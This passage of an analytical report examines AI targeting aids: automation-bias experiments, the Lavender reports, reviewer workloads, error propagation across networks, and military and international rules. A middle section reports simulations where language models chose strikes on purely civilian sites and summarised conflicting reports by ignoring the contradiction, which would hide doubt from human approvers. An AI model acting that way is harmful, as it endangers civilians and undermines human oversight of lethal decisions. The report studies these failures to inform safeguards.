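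When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3 percent of the time in the second (423 people). Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent in the second. The robot's answers did not depend on the truth, so it was wrong in roughly 72 percent of the disagreements in the first experiment, the same rate at which participants had initially been right.

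The participants had almost nothing but a fading memory to check the robot against. Those who reversed their answers had been less confident initially. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, which gave them a reason to defer to it. They had no good grounds for that rating, since the robot had told them it was fallible and nobody had shown them that it was good at the task. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an analyst would defer.

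*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes an earlier experiment that came closer to real targeting. In it, 64 engineering students had to choose which Tomahawk missile, already in flight, to redirect to a new target. They worked from a printed table of missiles and targets, once with the computer's ranking of the options and once without. Half of them also received intelligence that the computer's formula could not take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

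The ranking made the students much faster. It accounted for about 37 percent of the variation in their decision times, after setting aside consistent differences between individuals (a partial eta squared of .374). But it did not measurably improve their accuracy (p = .222), and they made more mistakes when the computer's advice was wrong than when it was right (p = .024). The students given wrong advice had a fact the computer lacked, as an approver is supposed to, and some still followed the advice. Cummings and Guerlain therefore removed the ranking from their next prototype but kept the software that worked out which missiles could reach the target, since that laborious search needed no judgement.

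*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports by far the largest experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aeroplane was their own side's or the enemy's. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. They changed their answer 23 percent of the time. After advice from the AI, the predicted rate of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for people in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most.

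Horowitz and Kahn interpret their results to mean that beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts get the balance about right. Their measure can't fully support this, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The participants were also so poor at the task that they would lose little accuracy by taking advice. In practice rounds with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5.

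### Cadets

Two recent studies deserve more weight because they tested people training to be officers. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aeroplane task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university.

In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aeroplane to check the advice. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, members of the public switched to its answer about 18.2 percent of the time and cadets about 8.3 percent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. As a share of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right, the figures were 9.0 and 3.9 percent. Cadets switched almost twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing and training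 as for one still in testing, while members of the public switched about equally often for both.

This is the best evidence that military trainees can resist a machine's mistakes, but it is limited. The cadets' figure is based on only 20 errors. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did and were much better at the task, getting 77 percent right in practice compared with the public's 52 percent. The adjustment should remove some of that advantage, but it can't show whether West Point taught the cadets to be careful or admitted people who already were. Kahn and colleagues think training probably helped but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

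The study also measured *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate the problem. The cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, about as many as there would be if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The study counts anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice, so a cadet who was right from the start and got matching advice from the AI would apparently be counted as averse to it.

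In the other study, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. They then had to decide how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians, or the reverse. After the advisers recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The advisers then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again.

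The dilemma had no correct answer, so these results are about the influence of advice, not about catching errors. No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, robot and human advisers had similar effects, and Kahn and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two among their cadets. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to a colleague. If so, replacing the software with a human analyst wouldn't remove it.

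### How far this applies to trained staff

Because the experiments tested students and online volunteers, they may underestimate how well targeting staff catch a machine's mistakes. An analyst who has spent years on one country's missile force knows what a launcher looks like, can consult other sources and has usually had more than ten seconds to decide. The gap between the cadets and the public suggests that skill and preparation matter.

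Other differences between the experiments and real targeting could make the results too optimistic. Volunteers aren't tired or under fire, and no superior is waiting for their answer. They also received wrong advice about half the time, whereas an analyst may see hundreds of good recommendations before a bad one. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. The remaining mistakes of a more accurate system could therefore be harder to catch.

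Training doesn't remove the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET at Georgetown University, concludes that cockpit design contributes to automation bias even among pilots. The Patriot crews Hawley studied were also professionals, though their training had taught them to trust the system.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, looked at a wider range of such crews. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examined four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. As engineers automated more tasks, operators went from controlling the weapon to passively supervising it, which left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

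Bode and Watts conclude that operators need to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the system's recommendations. They consider good training necessary but not sufficient. Because they chose systems that had failed, their cases can't show how often crews catch errors, and when a crew rightly rejects a recommendation, there is seldom an inquiry to study. The cases do show that armed forces have made people responsible for catching errors without giving them the means to do it.

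### The reports about Lavender

The best-known claims about rushed approval concern Lavender, software that Israel's army has used in Gaza. On 3 April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine. They said Lavender had given almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics of a militant they had. One source in the article, quoted by Longreads (2024), said the human role was often a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

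The officers also said the list held as many as 37,000 people at one point, and that the army knew the system was only 90 percent accurate. Fortune (2024) could not verify the account. If the 90 percent means that nine in ten people on the list were militants, 3,700 were not. Checking that a target is male would catch any women among them but none of the men.

The Israeli military denied the claims the same day, saying it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" (The Washington Times, 2024). It called Lavender a database and said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target is lawful (The Conversation). A few days later, a military spokesman defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets (UPI, 2024).

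Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the two accounts partly agree. In both, software assembles the information and a person then looks at it, but they differ on how much that person does. The military's statement describes what analysts must do but not how long they took, so the army could have a careful rule and still apply it carelessly.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports that operators had only seconds to review each target were probably wrong. They attribute the results to how much confidence in a target Israeli commanders required. Even if they are right, the reviews could still have been short. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the army used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy, but acknowledges that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the systems.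 The 20-second figure therefore still rests on one anonymous source, who was describing his or her own practice early in the war. Records of when analysts opened and approved each file, if the army kept them, would show how common such short reviews were.

### How much time there is for each target

An intelligence officer told another outlet, Middle East Eye, that it was "not feasible at all" for a person to review every AI-generated target in Gaza. Whether that is so depends on the number of targets and reviewers. Suppose 20 people work 12 hours each to review 1,000 targets in a day:

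20 people × 12 hours × 60 minutes = 14,400 minutes

14,400 minutes ÷ 1,000 targets = 14.4 minutes per target

This is about 14 minutes of one person's time, with no allowance for meals, handovers or waiting for a picture to load. It is about 43 times as long as 20 seconds, and enough to compare a recent satellite image with an old one, but probably not to find someone who speaks the local dialect or to ask another agency what a building is for. At 20 seconds each, the same 20 people could get through all 37,000 names on Lavender's list in just over ten hours.

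Preparing some targets in advance leaves more time to review the rest. If the staff had already studied 750 of the 1,000 targets and needed only five minutes to recheck each one, they would have about 43 minutes for each of the other 250. But a five-minute recheck helps only if the reviewer looks at something new. At Minab, the file was still wrong after the staff had had years to prepare.

If each reviewer spends 14.4 minutes on a target, a staff of 20 can cover 1,000 targets in a shift when each person works separately, but only 500 when two people must examine every target. To cover 1,000 with two reviewers per target, each reviewer could spend only 7.2 minutes on each one.

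The second reviewer may also be less careful than the first. Mary Cummings, who also ran the Tomahawk experiment, warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that people feel less responsible for a task when they share it. She suspects that they may share responsibility with a computer too, as if it were another member of the group. Her evidence comes from group work in general, not targeting, but several reviewers at Minab did leave the same error in place.

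Proposals for careful review should therefore state how many staff they require. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, recommends that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. With the 20 people in the example, reviews at three stages would leave 4.8 minutes per review. The proposal is sensible for a force that strikes 50 targets a day, but a force that wants to strike 1,000 would need many more reviewers or have to accept fewer strikes.

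In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues (2009) had people match missiles to missions and then tightened the schedule. Under time pressure, participants used the automation more often, but their overall strategies did not change significantly.

### The case for approval

Even a short review can stop a gross error, such as coordinates in the wrong country or a target that is plainly a hospital. An approver who is no more accurate than the machine can still catch such errors if the two make different mistakes. For example, software trained on pictures of vehicles may not account for the fact that a port closed last month or that a ceasefire began an hour ago.

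Approval also gives investigators someone to question. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each attack that relies on AI to generate or recommend targets. Some evidence suggests that this would make people more careful. In an experiment with simulated flights described by Cummings, participants who had to justify their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors and performed better overall. She also warns that a computer screen can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm they do. Requiring only a signature might increase that distance, because signers can tell themselves that the computer chose, so requiring an explanation seems more useful.

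Approval also slows the tempo of operations, which commanders usually see as a drawback. If every target needs 14.4 minutes of someone's attention, 20 people can't approve more than 1,000 in a shift, however many the software produces. This limit holds only as long as commanders enforce the minimum time per target.

However, the machine is sometimes right when the person is wrong. The crew of the Vincennes would have done better to believe their computer's altitude readings. Cummings and Guerlain summarise a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which those with accurate computer advice did better than those with none, and those with wrong advice did worse. Even in the robot experiments, participants who had started with the wrong answer were more likely to change it when the robot disagreed than those who had started with the right one.

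An approver can be less accurate than the machine and still be useful. Suppose software recommends 100 targets and is right about 90 of them. An approver with separate evidence judges 70 percent of the targets correctly, and the approver's mistakes are independent of the software's.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approver right | 63 | 7 |
| Approver wrong | 27 | 3 |

The software and the approver disagree about 34 targets, and the software is right about 27 of them. If the approver's opinion always prevailed, wrong judgements would rise from 10 to 30. If a disagreement only puts the strike on hold, the force attacks the 66 targets on which they agree, and three of those are mistakes. If the approver had relied on the same picture as the software and shared eight of its ten errors, a hold would have caught only the other two.

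The drawback is that the 27 good targets have to wait. Reviewing 1,000 recommendations would produce 340 disagreements, and spending an hour on each would take 340 hours. The 20 reviewers have 240 hours between them, all of which they have already used on the first look.

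## How can errors be stopped from spreading through the network?

When reviewers run out of time, some errors get past them. In a network, other people and programs then build on those errors, often without knowing how doubtful the original report was.

### How an error travels

In the drilling-rig example, the target list contained only the word "launcher", without the software's score of 0.81 or the analyst's note about the roof. Planners who later read the list see a guess that looks like a fact. A similar step occurs early in the strike scenario that Airwars invented. Algorithms flag twelve places where satellite images show unusual activity, and the army designates all twelve as potential targets, although "unusual" only means that something has changed.

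Small doubts also add up. Suppose a strike depends on a translation, on matching a phone to a person and on identifying some crates, and each judgement is 80 percent likely to be right. If the judgements are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. An approver who sees three confirmations cannot tell that the odds are roughly even.

Corrections often travel less far than the original mistake. Suppose someone photographs the rig with its mast raised, and an analyst realizes it isn't a launcher and deletes the entry from the database. By then a planner has copied the entry into a strike plan, a liaison officer has emailed the list to an ally, and a drone crew has marked the shed on its own map. Deleting the original changes none of these copies. When the allies next exchange lists, the entry may return to the database, looking like a new report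 from a second country.

Engineers who build tracking systems call this kind of double counting "data incest". *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the open-source tracking library Stone Soup, simulates it with two sensors and two computers that combine their data. One sensor reports to the main computer both directly and through the other computer, which mixes in its own data. The main computer therefore receives the same readings twice. Its tracks appear more precise than they would without the second route, although the underlying measurements are identical.

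If a radar can place an aircraft to within 100 metres, averaging two independent readings of that quality reduces the error to about 71 metres (100 ÷ √2). If the second reading is a copy of the first, the position is still only good to 100 metres, but software that treats the copy as independent will report 71 metres, or 10 metres with a hundred copies.

Stone Soup's solution is to remove the second route, which leaves the other computer with data from only one sensor. In *Integrating Covariance Intersection into Bayesian multi-target tracking filters*, Clark and Campbell instead merge estimates in a way that allows for unknown overlap. Merging two 100-metre estimates this way gives another 100-metre estimate, which wastes the second reading when the two are independent.

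Neither method would help if the same interference fooled two radars that had each made their own measurements, as may have happened before the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003.

### What a "hostile" label is worth

Even a very accurate computer can produce mostly false alarms when enemies are rare. Take the Defense Science Board's rough figure for Iraq in 2003, 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy. Suppose the computer detects every enemy and mislabels only one friend in 1,000. For each enemy:

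4,000 × 1/1,000 = 4 friends labelled "hostile"

1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20 percent of "hostile" labels are right

For the label to be right 95 percent of the time, the computer could make only one false alarm for every 19 real enemies. With 4,000 friends for each enemy, there would be 19 × 4,000 = 76,000 friends for those 19 enemies, so the computer could mislabel only one friend in 76,000.

Making one computer 76 times more accurate could be very hard. A second check could achieve the same result if it cleared 75 of every 76 mislabelled friends and never cleared an enemy. A working IFF system might come close, but only if the computer hadn't already used the lack of an IFF reply to decide that the aircraft was hostile, as Patriot's computer had.

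The reliability of a "hostile" label also depends on how many friends there are for each enemy. If there were only 100, the same computer's "hostile" labels would be right about 91 percent of the time. Patriot crews trained for heavy missile attacks, so they may have learned to trust the labels more than they should have in the war they fought.

### Why more checks may not help

Suppose a target passes three checks, each of which misses 10 percent of errors. If the checks are independent, very few errors get past all three:

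0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

Now suppose that a fifth of the errors come from a source that all three checks share, such as an outdated database entry, and that none of them can detect these errors:

(0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 0.001) = 0.2008, or about 20 percent

This is 200 times as many errors. A fourth check of the same kind would make almost no difference, because the shared errors would pass it too. Replacing one of the three with a check that uses separate data and misses 10 percent of every kind of error would reduce the total to about 2 percent.

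The one-fifth figure is an assumption, since nobody has published one for real targeting. But a force that wants fewer mistakes should probably find out what its checks have in common before it adds another check.

### Errors by language models

Language models can add errors of their own. Researchers have tested them on invented and historical scenarios, not in live targeting systems, and armed forces can now get newer models than those tested.

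*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured legal and moral risk in 90 simulated crises. In each crisis, a single model played six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. At least one country attacked a purely civilian target in 16.7 percent of simulations with Gemini-2.5, about a third with GPT-4o and 66.7 percent with LLaMA-3.1. The models also chose more harmful targets as the crises went on. The average casualty estimate for strikes on civilian sites and on sites with both civilian and military uses rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

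These results sound worse than they are. Half of the 30 actions the models could choose from were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and five were strikes on civilian sites. If every country used all its choices, a simulation contained 252 actions, and choosing at random would have produced 42 civilian strikes on average. LLaMA-3.1, the worst of the three models, averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation. Drinkall also had no human players for comparison. Still, a planning tool should never propose attacking a hospital or a refugee camp, and all three models sometimes chose purely civilian targets.

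Knowing the rules doesn't seem to stop models from attacking civilian targets. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 percent, with GPT-4o tied for the highest. Yet GPT-4o attacked civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. Recognising the correct rule among three options is much easier than noticing, in the middle of a crisis, that it applies.

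*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 made legally compliant recommendations 92 percent of the time, while the weakest model, small enough to run on a laptop, scored 31 percent. Compressing that model to run faster cut its score to 7.5 percent. Asking models to reason explicitly before answering raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average. Three of the nine models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored the recommendations using checklists written by experts in military law. On a small sample, five models using the checklists matched human experts about 89 percent of the time on average, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

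Conflicting information caused the most worrying failures. When Li and colleagues removed 40 percent of the information, the best model's score for the quality of its tactical decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.74. When they replaced 40 percent with contradictory reports from seemingly credible sources, the score fell to 0.48. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction instead of becoming more cautious. A summary that did the same would hide the disagreement from any human approver.

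### Errors passed between AI agents

The evidence on whether AI agents correct or spread each other's mistakes is mixed, and it comes from civilian tasks. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested chains of two or three models on questions about subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The next model corrected a claim in 35.2 percent of the hand-offs tracked, repeated a false one in 21.3 percent and made one worse in 7.3 percent. Answers contained fewer unsupported claims by the end of the chain but also lost some accurate detail.

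Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, found that a single false claim could spread through a whole group of agents. Their model treats a false claim like an infection. For a group in which each agent reads the messages of *k* others, the claim initially spreads if

β × *k* > δ

where β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from one other agent in a given round, and δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it. For agents that communicate freely with one another, the researchers estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. Even if each agent read only one other, β × *k* would be about 15 times δ. Cutting links would therefore do little unless the agents also became much better at dropping false claims. A program that traced the origin of each claim and intervened when necessary stopped the error from taking hold in at least 89 percent of runs.

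These results may differ because a language model has learned enough about photosynthesis in training to spot a mistake, but its only information about a particular farm shed comes from its sensors or other agents. The second experiment is probably the better guide to targeting.

A central checker can reduce the spread of errors but not stop it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, estimated that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a coordinating agent checked their work. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every arrangement with several agents did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

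### Remedies and their costs

The most basic remedy is to attach a source, date and level of confidence to every claim, and keep them attached when someone copies it. Software could then detect that two reports came from the same radar, and an approver at Minab could have seen that the description of the building was more than ten years old. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders*, an essay about military space systems, also recommends recording the options a system considered, their scores and the model version used. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would keep the reasoning a language model writes out, though this helps only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

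Such records take up bandwidth and screen space, and intelligence agencies dislike revealing their sources. A code could show that two reports share an origin without naming it. The Space Review argues that requiring these records before awarding a contract is far cheaper than adding them later.

Target records could also expire, dropping off the list of approved targets after a fixed period unless someone rechecked them against recent evidence. Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike, but with expiry they would have had to act to keep the school on the list, rather than to remove it. Rechecking 10,000 entries a year at an hour each would take about six full-time analysts. However, commanders in a hurry might renew entries in bulk, or analysts might renew them by copying the old description.

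To get corrections to every copy, the system needs to record who received each entry, send them any change and prompt them to confirm it. This might have helped at Minab, where an analyst's correction stayed in a separate tool, and on the Vincennes, where some of the crew may have kept using a track number that the network had reassigned. But the same process would also spread a mistaken correction or one planted by an enemy, so someone needs the authority and time to verify corrections.

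With alerts about failed links, crews would know when missing information means little. Alerts might have helped on the Gettysburg, whose watchstanders didn't know that their IFF was unreliable, and in the Tornado, whose crew had no warning of a transponder fault. But people stop noticing an alarm that sounds for weeks. Designers might also stop the computer from counting a missing IFF reply as evidence of hostility while the equipment is faulty.

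Checking separate data might have prevented several of the mistakes. A recent satellite image would have shown the school at Minab, an AWACS was correctly tracking the F/A-18 in 2003, and USS Sides could see that the Iranian airliner was climbing. Each check takes time, a working connection and often a sensor that another commander wants.

The default could be to hold fire when sources disagree. This might have saved the airliner and the F/A-18, provided the conflicting information had reached the people deciding. It wouldn't have saved the Black Hawks, because the pilots who fired on them believed their visual check confirmed an enemy. Holding fire can also let a real missile through, and an enemy could create disagreements by imitating friendly signals. The rule suits strikes on buildings, which can usually be delayed, better than defense against supposed missiles seconds from impact. Larry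 Lewis, whose work Brookings describes, recommends "tactical patience" for uncrewed systems, which can move closer to identify a target because losing a machine is better than killing the wrong people.

Some mistakes become apparent only after launch. Operators can still abort if the weapon has a working link, the new information arrives in time and someone has clear authority to stop the attack. Operators could have ordered the missiles fired at the F/A-18 to self-destruct, but people on the Gettysburg recognised the error minutes later, too late to save the first jet. The link costs money, and an enemy may jam it or try to take it over.

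Finally, reviewers can compare what a weapon hit with what the target file described, then send the result to the database managers, software developers and crews, which can prevent a repeat. Reviews should include near misses. Patriot crews struggled with false missile tracks for weeks before the invasion of Iraq, and a thorough investigation then might have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown. Reviews take analysts away from current operations and can embarrass commanders, who may therefore prefer to delay them.

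### Are some accidents inevitable?

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, doubted that remedies like these could be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that small failures will inevitably combine into a serious accident in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't easily detect. In a tightly coupled one, each event quickly triggers the next, leaving little time to intervene. Safety devices can add to the problem, since each is another part that can fail or confuse people.

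Nancy Leveson, whose method McCarthy applied to the Patriot shootdowns, disagrees. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. Designers must decide what the system should never do, such as fire at an aircraft that another sensor has identified as friendly, and give a person or mechanism the means to enforce that limit. That enforcer needs feedback and an accurate model of the system's condition. On this view, engineers and commanders decide how complex and tightly coupled a system is, and can change both.

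Perrow's theory fits the Patriot shootdowns well, because crews had seconds to sort out several failures. It fits Minab poorly, because that error stayed in a database for years and there was plenty of time to fix it. Leveson's emphasis on missing feedback explains Minab better. Both theories are hard to disprove, because a follower of Perrow can say of any safe system that its accident hasn't happened yet, and a follower of Leveson can find a missing control after any accident.

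Perrow and Leveson differ most on whether to add another safeguard. The Gettysburg's Cooperative Engagement Capability gave the ship more precise tracks, but IFF replies sometimes failed to attach to them, which is the kind of side effect Perrow warned about. Leveson would probably answer that the Navy should have tested that connection and restricted firing whenever it failed. If the target is a building, commanders can satisfy both by waiting for another look, which loosens the coupling. They can't wait if a missile may arrive in thirty seconds, and Perrow's pessimism is then much harder to answer.

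## What do military doctrine and international rules require?

Most remedies for errors that spread take time or money, so commanders may not adopt them unless a rule requires it, and few rules do. Governments have written detailed requirements for weapons that attack without a person's approval, but much looser ones for software that recommends targets for a person to approve. The law of war applies to every attack, including those made with either kind of system, but it doesn't specify which records an approver must see or how long a review must take.

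### The American directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, set a 3 September deadline for an update and required annual reviews after that. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

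The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks "without further intervention by an operator" and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon's software may still find, identify and rank targets and choose when to fire. The operator can select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole type, such as every tank of one model.

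Both kinds of weapon must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), someone must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, but it can then operate by itself, since the standard requires neither manual control nor a human in the loop. American policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

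Several of the directive's other requirements could have helped in the shootdowns. Trained operators must be able to understand the display easily and see the system's status. The relevant staff must be able to audit its data sources. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask for further instructions. Testers must also recheck the software after changes.

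The strictest requirement is the senior review. The Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. A second review takes place before fielding, with the acquisition chief replacing the research chief. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms or intended targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive all these reviews for urgent military need.

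Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and select only equipment, not people, as targets. This second exemption includes "networked defense", in which the weapon may be some distance from what it protects. Patriot in automatic mode would probably qualify. The exemption makes sense because a crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. But Patriot shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 after they were misidentified as missiles, and a network adds more places where a target can be mislabeled.

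The strike on the drilling rig would not need a senior review either, because a commander selected the target, which makes the bomb at most a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive's rules on testing and displays still apply to semi-autonomous weapons, but they may not apply to the labelling program, because the directive covers only "weapon systems". The Pentagon's dictionary defines that term broadly enough to include equipment related to a weapon, so a lawyer could argue that the program counts. Another lawyer could respond that the bomb works without the program.

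CSIS proposes treating targeting software as a weapon system, which would bring a network that does everything itself under the definition of an autonomous weapon system. However, CSIS keeps the condition that no operator intervenes further, so even a four-second approval by an operator would exclude a network from the definition.

NSPM-11 may apply more broadly than the directive. According to CSIS, it requires that people be able to monitor the results of AI systems and correct them, whether or not the systems are munitions. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s national security AI memo gets right and leaves unresolved*, note that it leaves accountability to the chain of command rather than outside regulators. The commanders who want the software will therefore largely determine how strict the requirement is. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat,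 asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if the revision sped up fielding or shortened testing.

### Who may approve a strike

The directive doesn't specify who must approve a strike. *Joint Targeting*, the doctrine of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, gives that authority to the joint force commander, who can delegate it. Decisions on especially sensitive targets can go to the secretary of defense or the president. Strikes with higher estimates of civilian harm also generally need a more senior approver.

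This sends the hardest cases to the most senior people if the file is right. In the drilling-rig example, the planners recorded the farmhouse as empty. If a family lived there, the mistake would have hidden the danger to them and made it less likely that a senior officer would review the strike. The same is true of a school that the database lists as part of a military base.

### The bill before Congress

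The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would turn much of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon would have to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would need a way for people to supervise them, stop them and take manual control, and would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection.

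The bill would also set up a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would prohibit the Pentagon, without exception, from using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt a separate proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting.

The text covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it could apply to Maven, while the directive probably doesn't. Its record-keeping requirement would help later investigators, but it would help an approver only if the system displayed the relevant part of the record, such as the age of a target's description.

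A statute would also be harder to set aside, since the waiver board that Hegseth created in January could not lift these provisions without Congress's permission. Enforcement might still be weak because the bill relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut by two-thirds.

The Senate committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons. The committee also adopted some proposals from Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The House committee's version mostly tells the Pentagon to consider these issues when it updates its directive. Congress had not enacted either version by 5 December.

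### NATO and Britain

In 2021, NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI, including AI used for decision support. They call for "clear human responsibility" and for systems that people can understand and switch off. The principles are political commitments, and each ally applies its own law and rules of engagement. An ally can refuse to take part in a strike that its rules forbid, which adds another legal review of the target, although its lawyers may be relying on the same file as everyone else. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, so its staff now face the same problem as the Americans.

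The British defence ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean a person supervising in real time or setting the weapon's limits beforehand. In 2024 the ministry added a directive on dependable AI that applies beyond weapons, so British rules probably cover targeting software more clearly than American ones do.

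The Digital Targeting Web will test how much these rules require in practice. In its Strategic Defence Review of 2025, the government promised more than £1 billion for the web and wanted it working in 2027. In the review's example, a sensor on a ship or in space finds a target, and an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation then disables it. Someone will have to decide what "context-appropriate" involvement means for the sensor's operator, who may not know which weapon will use the report. If the ministry applies the phrase only to the F-35 pilot, it will leave out many of the people and programs that identified the target.

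### China and Russia

China proposed in 2022 to divide autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon would be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop, have indiscriminate effects, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon would need all five characteristics to be unacceptable, so one that people could shut off would be acceptable. China can therefore support a ban without giving up much that it might want to build. A network in which an officer must approve each target would fall well outside the definition of an unacceptable weapon.

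Russia proposed an even narrower definition in a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks, which described a lethal autonomous weapon as an uncrewed machine, other than ordnance, that carries out missions without any operator involvement. This would exclude many loitering munitions, because they are ordnance, and any network with an operator in it. Russia also holds that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

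Neither country publishes anything as detailed as Directive 3000.09, so outsiders know less about the rules their officers must follow than about their diplomatic positions. CSIS judges that no country has fielded a fully autonomous drone, though Russia has come closest with its V2U. Russia is also developing Svod, software to connect its drones and other forces, after its theorists identified Delta, Ukraine's equivalent, as an advantage.

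### The draft rules in Geneva

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting "elements" for a possible new agreement. Its drafts from 2024 and 2025 described a lethal autonomous weapon as an "integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" that could select and engage a target "without intervention by a human user".

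*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) lists the changes that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, made to the draft in January 2026. He added the word "functionally", presumably before "integrated", which would help to cover machines that work together without being physically connected. He replaced "user" with "operator". He also restored "identify" alongside "select and engage", which worried some participants. If a weapon must do all three to be covered, one that gets its identifications from elsewhere might be left out. The chair added a paragraph to prevent that reading, but some participants thought it inadequate.

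Suppose an army wants to destroy missile launchers and can arrange the work in four ways. The table compares the American directive with the January draft.

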